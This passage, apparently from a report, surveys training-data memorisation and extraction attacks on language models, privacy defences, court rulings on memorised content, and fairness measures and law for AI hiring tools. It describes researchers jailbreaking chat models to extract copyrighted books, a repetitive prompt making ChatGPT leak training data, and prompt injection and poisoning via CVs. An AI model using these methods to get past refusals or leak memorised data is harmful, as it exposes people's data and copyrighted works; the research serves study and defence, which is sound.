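*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, measured how model size and prompt length affect memorization. The researchers gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted how many passages the models continued exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share by about 19 percentage points. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 65% when it was 450. Because larger models might just be better at guessing,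 the researchers also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%.

Repeated passages were unusually common in the test set, so these percentages don't describe training data as a whole. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that such figures are averages for particular models and methods. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), multilingual models tend to memorise more in the less-resourced languages within a group of similar languages.

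Because longer prompts extract more memorized text, someone who already has the first page of a confidential document can more easily extract the second page from a model trained on it than someone who has none of the document.

### Extraction, membership inference and reconstruction

Memorised text is stored in a model's weights, and extraction means getting the model to output it. An attacker needs only to be able to send queries to attempt this. Researchers usually measure extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. That test requires a copy of the text, which a real attacker may not have.

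In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can be damaging. If a company trained a model on the files of employees it had dismissed for misconduct, confirming that someone's file was among them would reveal the dismissal. Strong attacks need a numerical score from the model, such as the probability it gives to the record. The attacker also needs to know how the developer trained the model, and needs data similar to the training data and enough computing power to train other models for comparison.

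Reconstruction means working out the contents of a record that the attacker doesn't have, even if the model never outputs that record. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart produced recognisable images of people's faces from a face-recognition model, using a person's name and the model's confidence scores. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied an attacker with far more access, who has the model's weights and knows every training record except one. Hardly anyone has that much access, but a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against weaker ones.

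### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The first large demonstration of extraction was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, used several simple forms of membership inference to select those that seemed likely to be memorised, and checked 1,800 of these by searching the web and consulting OpenAI. They confirmed that 604, about one in three, contained memorised training text. Some included names, phone numbers or addresses, and some contained text that appeared in only one training document. The one-in-three rate applies to the selected samples, not to GPT-2's ordinary output.

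GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Chatbots get further training in how to answer users, and for a time this appeared to have reduced leaks of training data. In fact, the chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text rather than removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an odd, repetitive kind of request that made ChatGPT produce unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, each at least 50 tokens long and the longest slightly over 4,000 characters. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they confirmed the copies against a large collection of web text.

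### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, moved from extracting passages to extracting entire books. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models on 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the US. They gave the model only a short piece of each book's opening, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first because they refused.

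To rule out coincidences, they counted only blocks of at least 100 words that matched the original text almost exactly and appeared in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs do not include the jailbreaking.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact block | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, jailbroken | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
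| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1, jailbroken | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures aren't a ranking of the models by risk, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which limited what the researchers recovered, but the model may have memorised more. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and failed at the first step with every model.

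Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers had mainly chosen books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised, and many copies of famous books exist online. A CV that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to recover. The risk for the hiring assistant is greater if its developer fine-tuned it on a few thousand CVs, repeating each one several times.

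### What counts as proof of memorisation

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues later reported much broader results in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single copied passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

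Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the headline figure. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 outputs for each passage, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words (50 tokens). The summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model could produce some of the book's phrases without having memorised them. Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how often that happens. GPT-4o fine-tuned only on machine-written stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although Liu and colleagues describe this condition as producing almost no extraction.

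Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the words they counted as recovered came from matches of only five to nine words. Passages of 50 words or more covered roughly 3% of an average book. But such passages covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output, which neither coincidence nor a plot summary could plausibly explain. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that the long passages are genuine. The evidence shows heavy memorisation of some books, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce most of any popular book.

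Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, offer a way to settle such disputes. They run the same test on training text and on closely matched text that cannot have been in the model's training data, and they treat the second result as the false-alarm rate. On Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data and 1.84% of those from articles it was not trained on. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore probably correct predictions rather than memorized text.

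The comparison can also identify memorised text that the model will, in practice, never generate. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage from some books could count as memorised even if the model had only a 10⁻²⁷ chance of generating it, because matched text it had not seen was even less likely. No attacker could make enough attempts to extract such a passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

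The usual 50-token minimum suits novels better than personal data, since a phone number or a salary is far shorter. Developers can test for short secrets by planting a canary, a random made-up number, in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues ranked every possible number by the probability the trained model gave it and defined the canary's exposure as:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(canary's rank)

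A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values. If the model ranks the canary first among them, the canary's exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. If the model learned nothing about the canary, its rank will usually be somewhere in the middle and its exposure will be about 1 bit. An employer could ask a supplier for the canary's exposure before letting the supplier fine-tune a model on applicants' CVs.

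### Why average accuracy misleads in membership inference

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, and the training data includes 100 of them. One attack identifies half of those 100 but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It produces 50 correct identifications and 990 false ones, so the attacker has little reason to believe any one of them. Another attack identifies 5% of the 100 but wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It produces five correct identifications and about one false one, so it is a serious threat to those five people.

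An average measure would favour the first attack, but it can look reassuring even when privacy fails badly for a few people. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) that researchers should report the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less.

The same paper introduced LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record in question and some without it. For each model they measure the loss, which is low when the model predicts the record well. They then ask which group the target model's loss resembles more:

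Λ = p(loss | record in the training data) / p(loss | record not in the training data)

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

Training many comparison models takes so much compute that nobody had tried the method on a large scale with language models until Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did so in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, generally using 128 comparison models for each attack. They summarised most results by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

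Under typical training conditions, with one pass through the data, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Repeated passes increased the risk. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. The attack also worked better on long records and on those seen late in training.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 using attacks that needed much less computation. These studies had often used older text as members and newer text as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising the date. In controlled tests, these attacks often did little better than guessing.

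Membership inference succeeded on records that were very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the training data, whereas guessing would have found about 500. When prompted with the opening of the record that was easiest to extract among the 713, the model had only about a one in 100,000 chance of generating the rest. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it. A company that tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership risk.

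Hayes and colleagues worked with models much smaller than today's leading ones and had access that ordinary chatbot users lack. The attack is more realistic against a small model that a company fine-tunes on its own records and then shares.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever method they use. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

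Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. The number δ (delta), which developers set close to zero, allows a small departure from that limit. Developers usually meet the definition by capping how far each example can move the weights in one training step and then adding random noise to the step.

When ε = 1 and δ = 0, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the model can multiply the odds someone assigns to the developer having used a certain CV by at most e¹, or about 2.72. Someone who started at even odds could reach a probability of at most 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%, even with the weights and unlimited computing power. Someone who started at 1% could reach at most about 2.7%.

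The guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning general facts. If the model learns what accountants in Leeds usually earn, anyone can use that to estimate an applicant's salary, whether or not the applicant's CV was in the data.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much the guarantee reduced performance in a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has 1 billion parameters and was trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a set of difficult school science questions, it scored about 26%, compared with about 38% for Gemma 3 1B. Google put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. But Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted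 the model with 50-token openings from its training data.

With ε = 2, someone who starts at even odds can reach at most about 88% certainty. This limit applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to one person. If three sequences contained the same applicant's details, the guarantee for all three together would weaken to ε = 6, which allows 99.8% certainty. Fine-tuning a capable model privately on CVs usually reduces quality less than training privately from the start, but it protects only the CVs, not the data used to train the original model. The loss of quality can also be greater for small groups.

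### Deduplication, filtering, output checks and unlearning

Removing duplicates from training data is the easiest protection against leaks. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used training collection. Models they trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of quality. Deduplication does little to protect a secret that appears only once, and it can miss one that appears in many differently worded documents.

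Filtering removes personal details from the data before training. Software finds email addresses and identity numbers fairly easily but has more trouble with a sentence that identifies someone by their job and illness. Removing the most exposed records can also leave others more exposed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues called this the privacy onion effect in 2022, because removing one layer of records exposes the next.

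Output checks try to block memorised text before it reaches the user, without changing the model's weights. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1's refusals limited recovery to one chapter, and Gemini's filter against copied text stopped some answers until the researchers changed their settings. A filter that blocks exact copies can let through a slightly altered copy that discloses just as much about a person. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Liu and colleagues report that the original version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books and the chat version hardly did, but that fine-tuning brought most of the text back.

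Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Retraining without the data is dependable, but few developers can afford to do it for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, but the information may still be there. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) by storing the weights of supposedly cleaned models at lower precision, as many companies do to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge before the precision was lowered and 83% afterward.

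For the hiring assistant, the best choice is usually to keep CVs out of training. If the assistant looks them up in a database as needed, the company can delete one applicant's records the same day, along with any copies in memory and logs. The company then relies on access controls to protect the database, but these are much better understood than unlearning. If the company must train on CVs, it should deduplicate and filter them first and use differential privacy where it can accept the loss of quality. An output check is a useful last barrier, but it cannot make up for training on data that the company should have left out.

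### Whether a model contains what it memorised

A model stores a memorised passage only as numbers that make certain tokens likely, so nobody can read the passage by opening the weights file. Lawyers disagree about whether the model still contains the passage. If it does, the duties that apply to personal data or copyrighted works may apply to the model itself, even if a company only downloaded it.

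Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, so merely storing a model does not count as processing such data. That December, however, *Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

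The technical evidence is directly relevant to this test. The board lists resistance to extraction, membership inference and reconstruction among what developers can document. But it gives no figure for "insignificant", and the results depend on the attacker. Text with a 10⁻²⁷ chance of appearing poses little risk through ordinary queries, but someone with the weights may be able to confirm that the model memorised it. If a developer used personal data unlawfully and the model is not anonymous, a company that deploys it may have to show that it looked into the model's origins. Regulators can order corrective measures, up to deleting the model.

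In copyright law, the most important ruling for text came from the Munich Regional Court on November 11, 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court held both memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user to be acts of reproduction. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing training data but not training the model itself. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court reasoned that memorised lyrics serve no continuing analytical purpose. The same account mentions token probabilities often close to 100%, which are necessary to reproduce a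 long passage reliably.

The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction outside the exception, for six songs that the model produced from fairly simple prompts. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly and in a form that people cannot read. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* notes that the order includes a ban on storing the songs as parameters inside the model. Because unlearning works poorly, the surest way to comply would be to train a new model without the songs.

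Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI decision is under appeal, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the Suno judgment is not yet enforceable. England's High Court reached a different result in November 2025 in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that the model behind an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images. The Freelance regards the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of that one. The facts differed as well as the law, since the Munich court had recognisable songs in front of it and the English court found that the model did not reproduce Getty's pictures. Ahmed and colleagues point out that two US courts have found that training can be fair use, but neither case's plaintiffs presented convincing evidence that the model could output substantial parts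 of their works.

A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), he wants the court to decline the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use" of them. But he thinks a chatbot that retrieves and reuses news articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still considers the training questions in case the court takes them up, and concludes that training on protected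 works involves reproducing them.

If the judges follow his main advice, they will decide when a chatbot may reuse an article it has just looked up, but not whether a model contains what it memorised. A company that uses the same downloaded model in Munich and London could then be holding an unlawful copy in only one of the two cities.

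## How fairness and transparency are defined, measured and required by law

A hiring assistant can treat applicants unfairly even if nobody has attacked it. If managers mostly hired men in the past, a model trained on their decisions may rank women lower while every component works as its developer intended. A governance team needs its own measurements to notice this, and it has to choose a definition of fairness before it can make them.

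### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, A and B. Let G be an applicant's group and S their score, from 0 to 1. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the assistant selects them for interview, and Y = 1 mean that they are qualified, meaning they would do the job well.

The simplest measure is equal selection rates, which compares the share of each group that gets through:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

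An employer can check this without knowing who is qualified. Equal error rates, by contrast, compares the assistant's mistakes, so it requires that knowledge:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first line covers false negatives, the qualified people whom the assistant rejects. The second covers false positives, the unqualified people whom it selects.

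Calibration means that a score means the same for every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

In each group, then, 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 should be qualified. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) uses a weaker version that leaves out the final "= s". Under it, only 60% of applicants with that score could be qualified, provided the percentage was the same in both groups.

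*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the scores alone. The other two measures also require a decision based on those scores. An assistant that only displays scores has no false-negative rate until a recruiter picks a cut-off, and recruiters who pick different cut-offs can get different error rates from the same scores.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

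American employment cases often start from selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If the assistant selects 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 40 of 200 in group B, the calculation is:

60 ÷ 200 = 30%

40 ÷ 200 = 20%

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

Under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination, because courts also consider statistical tests and other evidence.

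The ratio ignores the number of applicants, which is one of its weaknesses. With 200 people in each group and no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more only about 2% of the time. If the assistant had selected 6 of 20 and 4 of 20, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time. Conversely, a large employer that selects 3,000 of 10,000 people in one group and 2,500 of 10,000 in the other passes with a ratio of 0.83, although chance would almost never produce a gap of that size.

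The choice of outcome also affects how large a disparity looks. The assistant rejected 70% of group A and 80% of group B, and these rates look much closer together than the acceptance rates of 30% and 20%.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose the assistant in this example scores every applicant either 0.8 or 0.1 and selects those with 0.8. The table also shows how many applicants in each group are actually qualified.

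| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8, selected | 60 (48 qualified) | 40 (32 qualified) |
| Score of 0.1, rejected | 140 (14 qualified) | 160 (16 qualified) |
| Qualified applicants overall | 62 of 200 (31%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 14 of 62 (23%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 12 of 138 (9%) | 8 of 152 (5%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 80% of the people with the high score and 10% of those with the low score are qualified. Yet a qualified applicant from group B has a one in three chance of rejection, compared with less than one in four for a qualified applicant from group A.

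The employer could try to equalise that risk by selecting more people from group B. It would need five more qualified applicants from the 160 with low scores, and because only one in ten of those 160 is qualified, it would have to interview about 50 of them. The share of group B's unqualified applicants who are selected would then rise from 5% to 35%. Of those selected from group B, 41% would be qualified, compared with 80% of those selected from group A.

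The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how a group's base rate p, its false-positive rate (FPR), its false-negative rate (FNR) and the share v of selected people who are qualified depend on one another:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

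For group A this gives 0.449 × 0.25 × 0.774, or 8.7%, which matches the table. If two groups have the same v but different p, they cannot match on both error rates, except in special cases such as when no unqualified person is selected.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Instead of error rates, they compared the average score of qualified people in each group, and likewise the average score of unqualified people. Call these averages y and x. If a group's scores are calibrated, its average score must equal its base rate:

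p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

Rearranging gives:

x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

If both groups had the same x and the same y, the right-hand side would have to be the same for both. But p/(1 − p) is 0.45 for group A and 0.32 for group B, so the two sides can match only if y = 1 and x = 0. The assistant would then score every qualified applicant 1 and everyone else 0. So calibration is compatible with equal average scores only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate.

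These proofs followed a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

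### Why the choice of measure is a value judgement

Mathematics can show which fairness measures conflict, but not which one an employer should give up. Equal false-negative rates protect qualified applicants in one group from being wrongly rejected more often than those in another. Calibration lets a recruiter interpret a score without considering the applicant's group. Equal selection rates may be the better choice if the employer distrusts its own records of who is qualified. Those records often consist of managers' past ratings, which may be biased, and scores calibrated to biased ratings repeat the bias. The employer also never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

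Calibration can also hide careless or hostile treatment. Suppose the assistant stopped reading group B's CVs and gave all 200 applicants in the group a score of 0.24, their base rate. The scores would still be calibrated, but with a cut-off of 0.5 no one from group B would get an interview. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* compares this kind of manipulation to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and warns that nobody can detect it from scores and outcomes alone.

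Since 1991 a US statute has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, based on race or sex. An employer therefore could not fix the error rates in the table by lowering the cut-off for one race. It could look for a better way to identify qualified people, which would reduce the errors in both groups.

### Audits of language models in hiring

An auditor can test a hiring model for bias without judging who is qualified, by changing only the name on a CV and comparing the scores. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random to suggest an applicant's gender and race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. The researchers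 estimate that at a given cut-off the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

If a company normally selects 30% of applicants, a disadvantage of three percentage points would lower one group's rate to 27% and give an impact ratio of 0.9. That is above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths guideline, but 300 fewer people would be selected for every 10,000 applicants from that group.

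Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made tests of hiring bias in language models more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under these conditions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed here. Editing the models' internal activity to remove the signals for race and gender usually brought the difference below 1%.

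The two audits produced similar results for women but opposite results for Black men. An employer therefore cannot tell from a published audit of the underlying model which group its own assistant favours, especially as developers have since released newer models. The employer can run the same test on its own system, with its own instructions and job descriptions, at little cost.

Changing names also reveals only one kind of unfairness. If the assistant deducts points for career breaks, it may score every CV the same whether the name is "James" or "Emily" and still select fewer women, because more women take such breaks. Only comparing selection rates among real applicants would show this.

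### Four kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" for at least four different practices, and an organisation can do well at one while neglecting the others. The table matches each with a rule in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The rules come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026.

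| Practice | Whom it mainly serves | Rule in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI is in use | Applicants and staff | The employer must inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them (Article 26) |
| Documenting the system | The employer that buys it, and regulators | The supplier must keep technical documents and provide instructions for use (Articles 11 and 13) |
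| Explaining a decision | The rejected applicant | A person whom a decision significantly affects can ask what role the system played and for the main elements of the decision (Article 86) |
| Opening the system to auditors | Regulators, and through them the public | Authorities get access to documents and training data, and to source code under stricter conditions (Article 74) |

A notice that a company uses AI lets an applicant ask for a human reviewer or apply elsewhere, but it does not show whether their score was right. Technical documents might show this, but applicants rarely see them.

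Explanations are the least dependable of the four when a language model writes them. The hiring assistant generates a few sentences to accompany each score, but they don't record how it calculated the score. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from clues such as an applicant's college and become biased, with no sign of the bias in their written reasoning. An employer can give a more reliable explanation by stating the criteria it set, the score, the cut-off and who made the final decision.

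Auditors can detect patterns that no single explanation would reveal, such as a ratio of 0.67 that appears only when someone counts hundreds of decisions. However, the quality of an audit depends on the access auditors have. Under Article 74, authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have exhausted other ways of testing it. Some of these disclosures can also help attackers.

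### What the EU AI Act requires of a hiring system

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Most of these duties fall on the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception is not available if the system profiles people, which scoring CVs would normally involve. An employer using the system is a deployer, but becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

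The main duties for a hiring system were due to apply on August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, on July 27, and postponed the duties for systems in Annex III to December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly or a public authority uses it. A private employer that buys a hiring assistant in mid-2027 may therefore avoid them for years. Article 86, on explanations, was not postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

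Article 10 requires the data sets used for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must record where the data came from, and look for and take measures against biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, which would include an assistant that learns from the company's own hires.

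Testing for bias often requires sensitive data. For example, calculating an impact ratio by ethnicity requires knowing applicants' ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of such data, but the new Article 4a permits it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission from providers to deployers. The organisation must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it on, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes this as resolving a practical deadlock.

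Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter must be able to understand the assistant's limits, guard against over-relying on it, override a score and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

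Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protections must deal with data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not mention prompt injection by name, but a hidden instruction that raises an applicant's score seems to fit Article 15's general wording.

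The EU has thus put resistance to attack in the same group of legal requirements as data quality and transparency. The subjects also overlap within individual articles. Article 15, for example, addresses fairness by requiring providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system that keeps learning. If an attacker planted CVs that taught the assistant to mark down one group, the provider might have breached Article 15 by not stopping the poisoning and Article 10 by not finding the bias.

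None of these articles sets a minimum impact ratio or a maximum attack success rate. They require "appropriate" accuracy and security, and leave the detail largely to technical standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management.

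### Two voluntary frameworks

Many organisations use voluntary frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It lists security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness with harmful bias managed among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a company can use it to organise the work of both its security and governance teams. McNamara, in *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, credits the framework with identifying prompt injection as a core concern. The framework itself mentions data poisoning and the theft of models, while prompt injection appears in NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI.

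ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in organisations. It calls for policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement, and outside bodies can certify organisations that meet it. A certificate shows that a company has such a management system, but not that its hiring assistant has an acceptable impact ratio or resists hidden text in CVs.

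### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median as that group's "selection rate".

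The law does not require a passing ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though publishing it might give rejected applicants evidence against the employer. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation, charged by the day.

Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but the researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that treats a tool's score as one factor among several may conclude that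 it is exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but an employer with a worse result has an incentive to decide that the law does not apply to it.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the city was also missing violations. The city department that enforces Local Law 144 had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law has created a method for measuring bias that other places could copy, but there is little evidence that it has made hiring in New York fairer.

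### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose recruiting software many large employers use. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. The case could make software suppliers, not just employers, liable for discrimination in hiring.

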